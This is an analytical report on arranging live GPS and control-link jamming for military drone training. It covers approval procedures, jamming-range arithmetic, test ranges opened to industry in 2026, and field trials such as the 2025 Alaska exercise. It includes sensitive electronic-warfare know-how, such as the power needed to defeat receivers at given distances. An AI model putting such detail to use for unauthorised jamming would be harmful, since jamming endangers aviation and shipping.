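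An existing clearance can save most of this work. Ranges and area coordinators can hold approvals for up to a year that cover a specified place, band, height and set of transmission settings. They can let any unit jam within those limits. If the company's plan fits, the company only has to book a slot and follow the conditions. If the plan exceeds the limits, for example by needing twice the approved power, the company has to start a new request. This gives units a strong incentive to train with whatever jamming the range has already cleared, even if the enemy uses something else.

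A unit with approval to jam must also stop on demand. The order is "cease buzzer", and the manual allows four grounds for ending approved jamming: flight safety, harmful interference, the need to protect military secrets, and a decision by the unit itself. The officer directing air defence operations for North America can also stop jamming that interferes with watching for an attack. Whoever calls for a stop should name the affected frequencies where possible, so that a problem with one band does not shut down every jammer within radio range. The company needs somebody at the jammer whose only job is to monitor a working radio on a frequency that the jammer will not block.

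### Why GPS has its own procedure

A separate Joint Staff manual, numbered CJCSM 3212.03 in 2011 and revised in November 2013, covers GPS jamming. As the Range Commanders Council described the process in 2017, a request went through the service's frequency office to the Joint Staff at least 60 days ahead. The military's Joint Spectrum Center evaluated the request, and US Strategic Command gave final approval, which required FAA headquarters to agree. The council told units to expect approvals to be "highly conditional and restrictive".

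The Coast Guard reviews requests for GPS interference tests for danger to ships. Under the U.S. Coast Guard's *Processing of Global Positioning System (GPS) Interference Test Requests* (2017), its navigation centre asks the local district about traffic, hazardous cargoes and how much pilots in the area rely on GPS. The centre can object, but the instruction gives the Department of Defense sole final authority and directs staff to seek a compromise. This seems to conflict slightly with the requirement for the FAA's agreement. The most likely explanation is that the military makes the decision but has committed not to approve a test if the FAA objects.

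During a test, the U.S. Coast Guard can call for a stop if jamming hampers a search and rescue, endangers traffic such as a gas tanker on its final approach to harbour, or appears where nobody predicted it. The instruction carries a 2022 warning that it may be out of date, so a unit near the coast should check the current contacts.

Many newer receivers also use a GPS signal called L5, at about 1,176 MHz, which lies inside a band that aircraft use for navigation and identification. The Range Commanders Council treats jamming or spoofing the navigation aids in that band as forbidden in nearly all circumstances. If a company gets permission to jam only the two older signals, its drone may keep navigating with L5. The exercise would then show only that the drone survived the permitted jamming, and an enemy would have no reason to leave L5 unjammed.

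### How far the jamming reaches

Engineers predict the affected area from the jammer's position, power and aerial. Software calculates the signal's strength across the surrounding terrain and at different heights, then compares it with the level at which each kind of receiver begins to fail. For tests of jammers that block the radio triggers of roadside bombs, the Joint Chiefs of Staff require maps of the affected area made with an FAA-approved model. The Joint Spectrum Center then has ten working days to check the inputs, including the coordinates, transmitter power and receiver thresholds. An error in any of these can move the boundary of the predicted area a long way.

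Height matters because the Earth's curve hides a ground jammer from low aircraft sooner than from high ones. Over smooth ground, the greatest distance at which the two have a line of sight is roughly

distance = 4.12 × (√jammer height + √aircraft height)

with the distance in kilometres and the heights in metres. The 4.12 allows for the usual slight bending of radio waves in the atmosphere.

If the jammer's aerial stands 10 metres above the ground, its line of sight to an aircraft at 300 metres (about 1,000 feet) extends 4.12 × (3.16 + 17.32), or 84 kilometres. For an aircraft at 10,000 metres (about 33,000 feet), it extends 4.12 × (3.16 + 100), or 425 kilometres, and covers an area about 25 times as large. A jammer meant for a drone in a single valley could in theory have a line of sight to airliners over several states.

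Jamming may have no effect on an aircraft even when the jammer has a line of sight to it. Suppose the aircraft's receiver fails once the jamming is 1,000 times as strong as the GPS signal, and the jammer transmits 10 watts equally in all directions. With a clear path, the receiver would fail out to about 127 kilometres from the jammer.

| Aircraft height | Limit set by line of sight | Distance at which the receiver fails |
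|---|---|---|
| 300 metres | 84 km | 84 km |
| 10,000 metres | 425 km | 127 km |

The low aircraft drops below the horizon before the jamming becomes too weak to affect its receiver. The high aircraft is still in view when the jamming becomes too weak, so its receiver fails in only about 9 per cent of the area in view. Hills would shrink both areas, as would the position of the aircraft's GPS aerial, which normally sits on top of the fuselage and receives less from below. Unusual weather occasionally carries radio waves past the normal horizon, so the line-of-sight figure is an upper bound only in ordinary conditions.

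By the same arithmetic, if the company's drone had a receiver that also failed at 1,000 times the GPS signal, the company would need only about 22 milliwatts to jam it from six kilometres away. Similar aircraft receivers would be affected only within those six kilometres. If the drone had an aerial that let it withstand 100 times as much jamming, testing it at the same distance would take 2.2 watts, and ordinary aircraft receivers would fail out to 60 kilometres. Drones that resist jamming better are therefore harder to test in the open, because the stronger signal they require disrupts civilian receivers over a wider area.

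The FAA warns pilots of planned GPS jamming through notices called NOTAMs. These typically give the times, a central point and a list of radii, with the largest radius at the greatest height. The FAA writes that GPS "may" be unavailable, because nobody can predict the effect on every aircraft. In the example above, a notice drawn at the line-of-sight limit would cover more than ten times the area in which the high aircraft's receiver failed. Pilots who fly through many such areas and see nothing unusual may come to treat the notices as false alarms and stop planning for the loss of GPS. A notice with a smaller radius would be more believable but would leave less margin for errors in the model, and the program that predicted too much jamming near the ground at Edwards could presumably predict too little elsewhere.

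### Airspace for the drone itself

Flying the drone requires separate permission from transmitting the jamming signal. The FAA sets aside airspace called restricted areas for activities dangerous to other aircraft, such as gunnery, and civil aircraft need permission to enter one while it is active. The drone must stay within the area's floor, ceiling and side boundaries. A military operations area gives less protection. Air traffic control keeps aircraft flying on instruments apart from the military ones, but a private pilot flying by sight can still enter.

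Jamming signals can spread beyond the boundaries of both kinds of airspace. If a restricted area stops at 3,000 metres, an airliner at 10,000 metres can legally cross above it, within the jammer's line of sight. A unit can have exclusive use of the airspace at its drone's altitude and still need the FAA to warn traffic far outside the boundary.

Height limits affect the jammer and the drone differently. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise that lower altitudes make approval of airborne jamming more likely, because a low jammer reaches less of the distant traffic. Flying lower keeps a drone that only receives the jamming away from other aircraft, but it does not reduce the jamming that reaches airliners. A hill may also block the jamming from reaching a low drone.

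Flight beyond the operator's sight is harder to approve. An operator who can see a small drone can bring it down if another aircraft appears. The FAA's basic rule for small civilian drones requires the operator to keep the drone in sight and limits flights to 400 feet, unless the FAA grants a waiver. Military drones fly under separate arrangements, which must also keep them apart from other aircraft. The company wants its drone to fly behind a ridge and lose its link, leaving the operator unable to see it or intervene. A restricted area makes that acceptable by keeping other people out.

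Range staff also need to know that the drone will stay within the range, even when a spoofed signal gives it a false position. One safeguard is a flight termination system, which lets staff destroy or crash a stray aircraft by radio. The Range Commanders Council gives this system the highest protection of any at a range and lists its standard frequencies as 421, 425 and 428 MHz. The 2011 manual required only local coordination for jamming in that part of the spectrum, so a planner who read only the frequency table could apply to jam the signal meant to stop the drone.

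### The case for civil aviation

Aircraft use GPS to navigate and to report their positions to controllers. RNT Foundation's *DoD Exercises Increasingly Jamming GPS, Interfering w/ Air Traffic* reproduces a summary by RTCA, an American aviation standards body, that describes two conflicting duties of the Department of Defense. The law requires the department to keep GPS reliable and available for civil use, while a presidential directive requires it to train forces in realistic conditions that include losing GPS. RTCA found that the number of jamming tests and the number of sites holding them had both been growing.

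The danger is greatest when a crew does not realise that its position is wrong. In August 2018, a passenger aircraft approaching Sun Valley, Idaho, in smoke strayed towards a mountain, and a radar controller noticed in time to warn the crew. In a report to NASA's confidential safety scheme, a controller linked the error to GPS interference from military tests and wrote that everyone on board would have died without the warning. NASA does not investigate such reports, so this one does not establish the cause. But the account is plausible, and a notice to pilots would not have been enough without someone watching the radar.

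During live jamming, crews and controllers have other aids, tests are announced, and anyone in danger can have the jammer turned off. These safeguards help most in good weather with a controller who is not busy. Turning the jammer off also takes time, because the crew must first recognise the problem and the message must then reach the jammer. If this takes three minutes, an aircraft covering 12 kilometres a minute flies 36 kilometres with a bad position. Civil aviation's caution also benefits the military, since a fatal accident that investigators traced to an exercise would probably lead to far more lost training time than any refused request.

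The company can reduce the risk and still hold the exercise by using the lowest power that will defeat its drone, pointing the aerial along the valley, transmitting in short bursts and choosing hours when few aircraft are nearby. Each measure makes the jamming slightly less like an enemy's, but the training is still much closer to combat than it would be with no jamming.

### The FCC's 2026 ruling on counter-drone tests

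Companies that build drones or counter-drone equipment have faced an additional legal obstacle in Section 333 of the Communications Act, which forbids wilful interference with authorised radio communications, including jamming. On 2 July 2026 two FCC bureau chiefs issued *Application of Section 333 of the Communications Act* (2026), a declaratory ruling that lets some non-federal testers jam without breaching that section.

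The ruling sets three conditions. The jamming must be used only to test counter-drone technology, or a drone's immunity to it, for use by federal, state, local, tribal or territorial authorities. The same organisation must control both the jammer and the equipment it jams. And the test must not cause harmful interference to anyone else's authorised station. The tester also needs an experimental authorisation from the FCC and must follow its terms.

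FCC rules define interference as the effect of unwanted energy on radio reception. The legal argument is that a company jamming its own drone on purpose wants that energy, so no interference has occurred in the legal sense. This reading fits the purpose of the law fairly well, since Congress passed the section in 1990 to stop people disrupting other users. The congressional report listed "intentional jamming" among the abuses, which weakens the argument, but its examples involved obstructing someone else's communications.

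The ruling does not cover the infantry company, which as a federal unit follows the military process described above. The FCC points to a companion ruling confirming that section 333 does not apply to the federal government. That exemption removes one possible offence but doesn't give the Army the right to use any frequency. The companion ruling also sets out when contractors and local police working with the federal government can share the exemption. Under the 2011 military manual, a contractor could use the Army's process if it had a US military contract, used jammers that the government owned or had contracted for, had a resident military representative to help it, and kept the approved clearance on file with the office running the contract.

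The ruling also does not cover jamming satellite navigation. A drone maker could use it to attack its own control link outdoors but would still have to test GPS failure by cable or in a shielded chamber. The ruling does not permit commercial operation or protect anyone from other laws, such as the criminal statute on aircraft sabotage. To avoid harming other users, the FCC suggests testing where a licence has returned to the agency and has no current holder. Its examples include a block of mobile-phone spectrum around Portsmouth, Ohio. Such a place may suit a radio test but have no airspace where the drone can fly out of sight.

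### Rules in Canada, Britain and Norway

American forces can also train in Canada under agreements between the two countries, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff require all electronic attack there, on any frequency, to be coordinated nationally through the defence headquarters in Ottawa. Units therefore can't use the local coordination that might be enough for jamming a control link in the United States.

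In Britain, the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006 requires most users of radio transmitters to have a licence or an exemption, and makes deliberate interference an offence. The Ministry of Defence, as part of the Crown, does not need a licence from Ofcom, the communications regulator, but it tells Ofcom about planned GPS jamming, and Ofcom publishes the dates and places. In 2011 the ministry suspended GPS jamming during a naval exercise off Scotland after fishermen complained that it put them at risk.

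Norway also forbids unauthorised jamming, but its communications regulator, Nkom, helps organise a yearly event called Jammertest on the island of Andøya. The organisers transmit jamming and spoofing signals in the open air, and visitors test their receivers, vehicles and drones against them. Visitors avoid most of the work of arranging the transmissions but, as at the shared jamming event at Edwards, have to accept the organisers' date and plan. A military unit has more freedom to design its own exercise under the British arrangement, but Jammertest is more useful to a small company that could never get a jamming permit alone.

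### Planning the company's night

Under the 60-day rule, the national office must receive the request at least 60 days before the flight, so a unit that starts work only 60 days ahead will miss the deadline. If the FAA and FCC take their full 30 days and the approval has to arrive ten working days before the flight, only about 16 days remain for questions and corrections. The timetable below assumes that the company wants GPS jamming and that no existing clearance covers it.

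| Time before the flight | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| 12 months | Ask the range's spectrum manager whether the site is suitable; check that every transmitter has its spectrum certification; apply for any missing frequency assignments |
| 6 months | Settle the jammer's place, power and frequencies; predict its reach; reserve airspace |
| 4 months | Discuss the draft with the area coordinator, the FAA's regional office and neighbouring units |
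| 3 months | Send the request up the military chain |
| 60 days | Confirm that the national frequency office has it |
| 30 days | Answer objections; offer other hours or lower power |
| 10 working days | Receive the approval; check its conditions against the plan |
| 1 week | Confirm range frequencies and the stop procedure |
| The night itself | Test the stop call before transmitting; keep a log of every transmission |

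The permission in the first row can take the longest to get. The Range Commanders Council says an ordinary frequency assignment takes three months to a year, usually no more than six months. A drone bought quickly from a commercial maker may lack the certification needed to apply for one, so its operators could be allowed to jam its control link but not to turn the link on.

Units also run into trouble when they request more than the exercise needs. A request for any frequency, day or night, for a month is convenient for the unit but invites every affected agency to object. Missing coordinates, an optimistic power figure or an unexplained need for high altitude can send the request back. The request can also conflict with another unit's plan to use the same frequencies that night, or with the arrival of a large tanker at a port. Secrecy causes further delay, because a map of where the jamming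 works can reveal a weakness in the equipment. Under the 2011 manual, units should send requests to test jammers against roadside bombs by secure means, even when the text is unclassified. The manual gives the deadline for those tests as 45 days in one passage and 60 or 65 in others, so a cautious planner would use 65.

A company can request permission at short notice, but the service's frequency office decides whether the need is urgent enough to hurry the other agencies, and forgetting the deadline is a weak reason. Preparing a second version of the exercise from the start is safer. If the FAA refuses the satellite jamming, the company can still jam the control link under local coordination and block the drone's position data in software. The staff would still lose contact with a drone that really did not know its position, but the flights would no longer test its satellite navigation antenna.

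## What current ranges cannot reproduce, and what is being added

Even with approval to transmit a false satellite signal, the company still needs a place to fly. The site must have room for the drone to cross a ridge and search a defined area, jammers that resemble an enemy's, instruments that record what happened, and enough free nights. Few American sites offer all of these, and the Army opened its newest ones in 2026 mainly for manufacturers.

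### A checklist for judging a range

A unit can compare sites by asking the same questions about each. The right-hand column gives answers that would suit the company's mission.

| Item | Question for the range staff | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bands and power | What may a jammer transmit here, how strongly and at what hours? | Control link and GPS, at a strength that defeats the drone from six kilometres; a way to switch off the drone's L5 reception if nobody may jam it |
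| Airspace | How far may a drone fly out of its operator's sight? | About 11 kilometres, plus room for a drone that strays |
| Terrain | What will block the signals and confuse the camera? | A ridge, open fields and some farm buildings |
| Threat emitters | Which enemy jammers do these copy, and how recent is the information? | Noise and spoofing from several directions, with crews free to change technique |
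| Instruments | What records the drone's true position when GPS fails? | Tracking that does not use GPS, and a log of signal strength at the drone |
| Systems at once | How many drones can fly together? | At least four |
| Dates | How many hours can one unit have, and how soon? | About 30 hours, well before it deploys |

Some sites are too small. The company's search box covers six square kilometres and begins eight kilometres from the launch point. Muscatatuck, an Indiana training centre with streets and buildings that staff can rearrange, has 1,000 acres, or about four square kilometres, so even the box would not fit. Camp Atterbury, also in Indiana, has more than 34,000 acres, according to MeriTalk's *Army Expands Drone Testing Initiative to Indiana National Guard Sites*. That is the area of a square with sides of nearly 12 kilometres. The mission would fit there, but a spoofed drone would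 have very little room to stray off course.

The last two rows of the checklist affect each other. Suppose ten teams share a five-night event, with five hours of jamming a night and half an hour per flight. If only one drone can fly at a time, each team gets five flights, and the company needs twelve events to reach 59 runs. At one event a quarter, that takes about three years, and the drone's software will have changed several times by then. If four drones can fly together, three events are enough, though the runs would be less independent.

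### The ranges that already jam GPS

White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico does well on much of the checklist. According to the range's *Delivering Tomorrow's Readiness*, it is the Defense Department's largest fully instrumented open-air range and serves both training and testing. But the Army, Navy, Air Force, other agencies and allies use it, so an infantry company would compete for dates with much larger programmes.

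White Sands is also one of only two American sites where cellular and GPS jamming regularly takes place, according to Defense One's 2025 article *Special operators seek larger ranges for electronic warfare and drone development*. The other is the Nevada Test and Training Range. The article cites a Joint Staff manual, and the latest known editions of the Joint Staff's jamming manuals date from 2013, so the description may be more than a decade old.

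The claim of "two regular sites" may also be narrower than it sounds, since a site that regularly jams GPS but never mobile-phone signals might not count, nor might one that jams both once a year. Defense One itself names Fort Bragg in North Carolina and Edwards in California as occasional sites for GPS jamming, and its photograph shows a high-power GPS jammer at the Mountain Home Range Complex in Idaho in September 2023. Quinn, George and colleagues, from the Air Force squadron that runs NAVFEST, write that the shared jamming events began 20 years ago and train people as well as test equipment. The figure is a fair indication of how hard it is to find a site, but it undercounts the places where the military has jammed GPS.

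Defense One also counted only ten FAA advisories of GPS interruptions in 2025, but this figure is more doubtful. One advisory might cover a single evening or several weeks of nights, so ten could mean very different amounts of jamming. The article seems to have appeared before the year was over, and it does not specify which series of notices it counted. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the growth in tests that RTCA, the aviation standards body, had found earlier. Hours of transmission by site and band would be a better measure, and the ranges' logs should contain them because units have to report and record what they transmit.

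The U.S. Army's *Army teams operationalize warfighting systems in Western corridor experiment* quotes Major General Patrick Gaydon, who heads the Army Test and Evaluation Command, as saying that several Army test and training ranges can already replicate degraded, denied and intermittent communications. This is consistent with the two-site claim, because a range can disrupt a radio network without disrupting GPS. A unit willing to train without GPS jamming therefore has more ranges to choose from than the two-site claim suggests.

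### The commanders' complaints

At a special operations conference in Tampa in May 2026, two senior commanders complained about ranges. Breaking Defense's *To train for contested environments, SOCOM and SOUTHCOM want more ranges, authority* reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, blamed spectrum rules and the FAA, which controls how high drones can fly even over military bases. He wanted more "exquisite" ranges and thought they would need both money and new legal authority.

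General Frank Donovan, the head of US Southern Command, said he had no training ranges where his forces could use such systems "to any level of their capability". He described a base where a civilian road runs between the launch site and the training area. His people need special approval and must stop traffic each time a drone crosses the road. He said the difficulty was greatest when they wanted to train without communications.

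Both men were asking for resources, so they had reason to make the situation sound bad, but their examples are specific enough to be credible. The examples also show that better jammers would solve only part of the problem. A new emitter would not solve Donovan's problem with the road, but moving the launch site to the other side might, and that would probably cost less than a high-end range.

The Army's special warfare school at Fort Bragg has had to go elsewhere to attack students' drones electronically during its six-week course for robotics technicians. Defense One reports that instructors chose a range complex in Alabama, where they can interfere with how students program and pilot the drones but can't turn on GPS jammers. The students therefore practise losing a control link while the drone still has GPS, and may come to overtrust its automatic return. The school was also preparing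 to ask the FAA, the FCC and other agencies for more places to jam, at least temporarily.

Straight Arrow News' *Army wants drone testing to look more like Ukraine's battlefield*, citing CBS, reports that some counter-drone training includes no jamming, partly because of domestic restrictions. A crew trained this way may know how to track and shoot down a drone but may never have had its radar picture or radio fail while doing so.

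Some units have found a way to train without waiting for a range. At the Ivy Mass exercise, the 4th Infantry Division used a small device that fits into the cable of a vehicle's communications system and imitates the effects of jamming. According to the U.S. Army's *Emulating the invisible threat*, the device transmits nothing, so the unit avoids much of the usual coordination with local and federal agencies. Like other forms of injection, it leaves out the effects of the aerial and the terrain. For a staff that mainly needs practice at losing contact, it is still much more useful than waiting for a range.

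### Policy, law and money

The Department of Defense adopted a policy of realistic training long before Bradley complained. Its *Electronic Warfare (EW) Policy* (2014), amended in 2018, gives priority to training against representative threats at all large exercises and commits the department to providing representative training ranges.

Under this wording, an infantry company could easily go without, because its night exercise is not a large exercise. The priority also applies to virtual training environments as well as live ranges, so a headquarters could argue that its simulator counts. Responsibility for the ranges is divided, and none of the officials who share it can order the FAA to clear the airspace over a valley. The Department of Defense gives the under secretary for acquisition oversight of test and joint training infrastructure, tells the under secretary for personnel to collaborate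 on the training part, and leaves the services to organise, train and equip their own people.

More recent policy seems to have helped. Lieutenant Colonel Nicholas Caputo, a battalion commander at the special warfare school, told Defense One that his predecessors had made little headway with the civilian agencies a year and a half earlier. He credited new Pentagon efforts, including one launched in July 2025, presumably the drone memorandum of that month. But the talks he described had only begun, and the school had not yet submitted its request.

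Congress had also taken up the problem. Defense One reports that the then-current defence authorisation bill would link testing sites to make ranges more available and require electronic warfare in certain exercises involving special operations forces. Linked ranges could help a unit find a free date. The exercise requirement could help Bradley's forces but would do little for an ordinary infantry company. As described, neither provision permits GPS jamming.

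Bradley told the Tampa audience that his command's budget had "flat lined" since 2019. After seven years of inflation, the same budget buys noticeably less, while a modern range needs emitters, tracking radars and people to run them. A requirement for realistic jamming therefore competes for money with the training that units already do. According to Breaking Defense, the Pentagon says it is working with the FAA to give bases more freedom, at least to defend themselves, but defending a base against a stray drone is quite different from jamming one's own drone for a week.

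### The sites opened to companies in 2026

In June 2026 Dan Driscoll, then Army secretary, said the Army would look into adding electronic jamming to ranges where industry and soldiers could train in conditions like Ukraine's. The Army was considering two American ranges, according to CBS News' *Army looking into using 2 U.S. ranges for testing*, and Driscoll also wanted a foreign site for more aggressive tests.

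On 7 August the Army opened five test sites to private companies, four in the United States and one in Morocco. According to the U.S. Army's *Army opens premier test ranges to private industry for rapid innovation* (2026), companies can use them for their own research, development and experiments, even without a government contract. The announcement does not give an infantry company a new way to book a jammed range, although the plan in June had included soldiers.

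Driscoll justified the change by saying that a company could need 12 to 18 months to get a test, according to Associated Press' *Army opens Michigan test range to small companies* (2026). The figure covers companies' waits to test, not soldiers' waits to train, and Straight Arrow News attributes waits of that length to only some vendors. The Army had already begun to relax access. TWZ's *Army Scales Back Barriers To Access Its Top Testing Ranges* reports that Gaydon told firms at an earlier conference that he wanted them on the ranges.

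The table summarises the public descriptions of the sites, including two that the Army added in Indiana in October. The Army's booking website lists further details for each range, so "none specified" in the table does not mean that jamming is impossible at that site.

| Site | What it offers | Jamming described | Users described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dugway, Utah | Very large area; long-range weapons | None specified | Companies |
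| West Cibola, part of Yuma, Arizona | Drone and counter-drone tests only | None specified | Companies |
| Camp Shelby, Mississippi | National Guard training centre | None specified | Companies and troops |
| Camp Grayling, Michigan | Varied terrain, four seasons, restricted airspace to 23,000 feet | GPS and data links, at scheduled events | Companies and troops |
| Camp Atterbury and Muscatatuck, Indiana | Airspace corridor to 40,000 feet; urban site | None specified | Companies and troops |
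| Tan-Tan and the wider training area, Morocco | Open land, little air traffic | "Full electromagnetic spectrum", with no published limits | Companies, American and Moroccan forces |

A company testing a cruise missile would choose a different range from this list than one testing a small quadcopter. Military Times reports that Dugway takes long-range weapons, while West Cibola was open only to drones and counter-drone equipment. Elsewhere at Yuma, the Army has set aside lanes for counter-drone tests. According to Defense Daily, an Army general praised their "exquisite instrumentation", which helps a vendor work out why a system is failing. This instrumentation meets one item on the checklist very well, but it isn't evidence that anyone may jam GPS there.

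Camp Atterbury had also hosted drone work before its October expansion. WRTV's *Camp Atterbury shows off its developments in military drone technology* describes a Pentagon programme of experiments there, in which soldiers learned to use equipment and gave feedback on it. The expansion gives commercial developers another way to get access to the site. Its airspace corridor should make flights easier to arrange, but it should not make GPS jamming any easier to arrange.

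### The jamming event at Camp Grayling

Camp Grayling has done the most to make live jamming more available. The Army scheduled what it called an "electromagnetic unreliability" event there for the week of 13 September. Companies could test drones and counter-drone systems against jamming of GPS and data links, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Range Access Effort Draws More Than 120 Companies*. DefenseScoop (2026) had reported that such conditions are costly for industry to recreate. Before the event, small firms were largely limited to testing on a bench, in a chamber or by invitation at something like the 2025 Alaskan trial described in ArcticToday's *Jammed and confused*.

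In November Gaydon told an Army association meeting that one Camp Grayling event had used 17 emitters and that companies could adjust their systems and try again. MeriTalk's *Army's Permissive Test Ranges Aim to Speed Industry Testing and Fielding* reports that the squadron behind NAVFEST was among the organisations supplying the equipment. The number of emitters is encouraging because enough of them transmitting together on the same band could overwhelm even a seven-element aerial like the F-35's. The test would be much easier to pass if the emitters transmitted one at a time, each on its own frequency.

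Adjusting and retesting a drone is a sensible way to improve it, but results from before and after a change cannot be combined into one reliability figure. Gaydon reported the number of tests but not the number of systems that failed, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate from the autumn events.

The paperwork may be more useful to a commander. MeriTalk reports that the test command aims to give companies initial feedback within 14 days, along with documentation of the test environment. A commander whose unit is about to receive a drone can ask the maker for that document and check which bands were jammed, how strong the jamming was and which software version was tested. The tests are for companies' internal use, so a maker with poor results may prefer not to share them, and a refusal would be worth noting.

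By 17 November the average wait for a range was 33 days, against the Army's goal of 30. ExecutiveGov reports that 15 companies had finished, 14 were ready to start and 93 were still being processed. If the average covers only the first 29 companies, it leaves out most of the requests, some of which may have been waiting since August. If those 29 averaged 33 days and the other 93 end up averaging 80, the overall average would be about 69 days. That would still be a large improvement on 12 months, but more than twice the goal.

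In the quickest case, Covenant Industries tested a cruise missile in Morocco after a 13-day process. But MeriTalk reports that the Army had approached the company at short notice and asked whether it could bring the missile. Firms that apply through the website don't start with an Army invitation, so this case doesn't show how long an ordinary request takes. MeriTalk also notes that range time still costs money, although shared events can reduce each company's bill.

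The Army plans three more jamming events for 2027, so companies may get slightly fewer than the one a quarter it had expected in August. *US Air Force, Army eye industry access on test ranges* (Seck, 2026) reports that the Air Force is also working with the Army on access for approved defence firms. The Navy already lets companies use facilities at nearly all its warfare centres through formal agreements, according to ExecutiveGov.

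### Company tests and unit training

Opening a training base to companies can reduce the time available to soldiers. Camps Grayling, Shelby and Atterbury all belong to the National Guard's training system, and Driscoll wanted enough demand from industry to keep the ranges running up to three shifts a day, MeriTalk reports. If companies take most of the nights when jamming is allowed, makers will learn a lot about their drones, but the troops who will operate them will keep training with a good signal. Gaydon's command is preparing an assessment for Army leaders on how to balance testing with readiness.

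Soldiers use the Michigan site. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated the National All-Domain Warfighting Center, which includes Camp Grayling and a second base at Alpena. BGR's *The US Department Of Defense Officially Has A Drone Testing Location* calls it a testing site, whereas the Michigan Governor's Office's *Gov. Whitmer Joins Secretary of the Army at Announcement of Camp Grayling* (2026) describes a national range for training with uncrewed aircraft. The centre has 17,000 square miles of military airspace and a 60-mile corridor for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight. The company's drone can fly 75 kilometres on a full battery or tank, so the corridor is long enough for its whole mission, including a long return leg.

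The centre's largest known drone event of the autumn was part of Drone Dominance, a $1 billion Pentagon buying programme. Between 7 and 22 November, 17 companies were due to put drones into soldiers' hands at Camp Grayling. Michigan Public's *Camp Grayling to test combat drones. Towns, hunters fear impact on area* reports that the garrison commander, Colonel Lucas Lanczy, said the soldiers would be "evaluating" which drones they wanted to take into combat. The article does not mention jamming. Soldiers who choose between drones without jamming may prefer the one with the sharpest picture or the lightest controller, and discover only later which of them copes with a lost link.

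Inviting a few units to each jamming event would be a cheap improvement. The emitters are already running, the FAA has already warned pilots, and a commander and staff in a tent could lose contact with their drone under the same signals that the companies are paying to face. The unit would have to accept the companies' timetable and could not ask for surprises, but its drone would really lose both its link and its position fix, which is hard for a unit to arrange alone.

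Tests planned in Morocco come closer to serving soldiers as well as companies. The Vanguard USA, citing other outlets, reports that the Army plans to test up to 15 counter-drone systems at Tan-Tan in February and March 2027, in demonstrations led by soldiers. More evaluations would follow in April and May during African Lion, a multinational exercise. Because these trials focus on stopping hostile drones, including small ones that emit no radio signals, they will show only indirectly how an American drone behaves once it loses contact. They may at least show soldiers that a drone can be dangerous without a radio link.

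### Neighbours, foreign observers and host states

The November event closed 21,633 acres around Camp Grayling's Range 30. The closure covered opening day and half of Michigan's firearm deer season, which runs from 15 to 30 November. The Guard points out that the land makes up less than 0.3 per cent of the state's public hunting land, but the closure still affects people who use or depend on that area. Ed Palmer's family has camped on the same spot since 1930, and the owner of a nearby 17-room lodge told Michigan Public that visitors who are turned away once may start going elsewhere.

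Residents also dispute what the base is for. Lacey Stephan, the township supervisor, regards Camp Grayling as a training base and objects to its use as a proving ground. Lanczy replied that no testing was taking place, since testing produces reports on how a drone performs, while his soldiers were deciding whether the drone met their needs. The distinction is reasonable in principle but was awkward to defend in public, because the official closure notice warned people to stay away from "active testing zones", according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Military drone testing in Northern Michigan impacting firearm season for deer hunting*.

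The dispute began in 2022, when the Guard asked to add 162,000 acres of state land for exercises that would have included drones and electronic warfare. Dozens of local governments opposed the request, and the state's natural resources department refused it. An April 2023 agreement instead lets the Guard apply for permits for such activities on 52,000 acres. Range 30 lies outside that area, on land the Guard already leases, and a department spokesperson says the lease gives the Guard full authority to hold exercises there.

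Support for the site is stronger further away. In The Ticker's *New Test Range Designation For Camp Grayling*, business leaders and a college instructor in Traverse City, 50 miles away, look forward to drone companies, jobs and more students. Much of the benefit may therefore go to people the closures don't affect. The Guard could ease the conflict by publishing dates a year ahead and avoiding the opening week of the season. It did not wait this time because some of its members were due to deploy to combat zones within months.

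A foreign intelligence service could also study open-air jamming, using a receiver near the fence or a satellite overhead to record which frequencies the Americans jam and for how long. If it could also watch the drones, it might learn which signal made them turn back. The electronic warfare directive addresses this risk by requiring the department to evaluate its systems for exploitation by foreign intelligence. Units can reduce the exposure by keeping their newest techniques for the bench or the chamber and transmitting outdoors only what an enemy already knows. Live training will then lag behind the techniques that matter most, so commanders should learn from the engineers which ones they have never faced outdoors.

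A foreign range avoids some American restrictions but makes the training depend on the host's consent. According to The Vanguard USA, the Army says that Africa offers "open spectrum, uncongested airspace and diverse terrain" that ranges at home and in Europe can't easily match. As Bradley observed, every nation regulates its spectrum. Morocco's government could end the arrangement in the middle of a training programme because of a change of policy, a new airline route or an unrelated dispute. The Army also plans a drone academy for regional allies at Tan-Tan, which will bring more foreign personnel close to the equipment.

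Morocco's distance limits how much small units can use it. A missile maker can ship one missile and a dozen engineers, but an infantry company has to bring its soldiers, vehicles and drones, and will probably go once a year at most. It would make sense to spend those few nights on wide-area GPS jamming, which the FAA would never approve over Michigan, and to practise losing the control link at home.

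## What field trials and combat under jamming have shown

Public evidence on how autonomous drones behave under live jamming comes mostly from a small American trial, a few large Army exercises and the war in Ukraine. None of it gives a failure rate the company commander could use as it stands, but it is more useful for showing how drones and people fail and how easily observers blame the wrong cause.

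### The Alaska trial of June 2025

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, brought five companies to a range near Fort Wainwright for four days. Albon reports that most had never flown their systems outside a laboratory. Soldiers from the 11th Airborne Division jammed the systems. Two of the companies, AeroVironment and Dragoon, brought one-way attack drones for Artemis, a DIU project seeking cheap drones that could fly a long way and hit a target while an enemy jammed their navigation and communications.

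The soldiers set up six jammers on a mountaintop and first tried to jam the drones' control links. Much of their equipment was more than 20 years old, designed for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and unsuited to radios that change frequency. It had "hardly any effect", according to Stockman in *Drones are key to winning wars now. The U.S. makes hardly any*. By the end of the second day the soldiers had shifted towards satellite navigation, and their results improved.

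AeroVironment's drone at first failed to launch. One later flew a long distance and hit a target using GPS, but none hit a target after soldiers blocked GPS. One crashed into a mountain, narrowly missing some of the soldiers. Defense News (2025) describes the drone's navigation as independent of satellites, so the failures cast doubt on its most important feature. The company called the drone an experimental variant.

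Dragoon's drone had engine trouble, then navigation trouble, and on one run flew past its target and caught fire. On the last day it recognised an armoured personnel carrier and dived into it. This counted as a success, although it was the wrong vehicle. Finding and hitting any vehicle was progress for a developer, but a commander deciding whether the drone may attack alone should count this strike as a failure.

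DIU wanted to see whether companies could fix a problem overnight, and several made progress. By the end, both attack drones were coming down closer to their targets. The soldiers were also learning which jammers worked, and had the most success with a suitcase-sized one called a Magpie. Because both the drones and the jamming changed, the fourth day's results can't be fairly compared with the first's.

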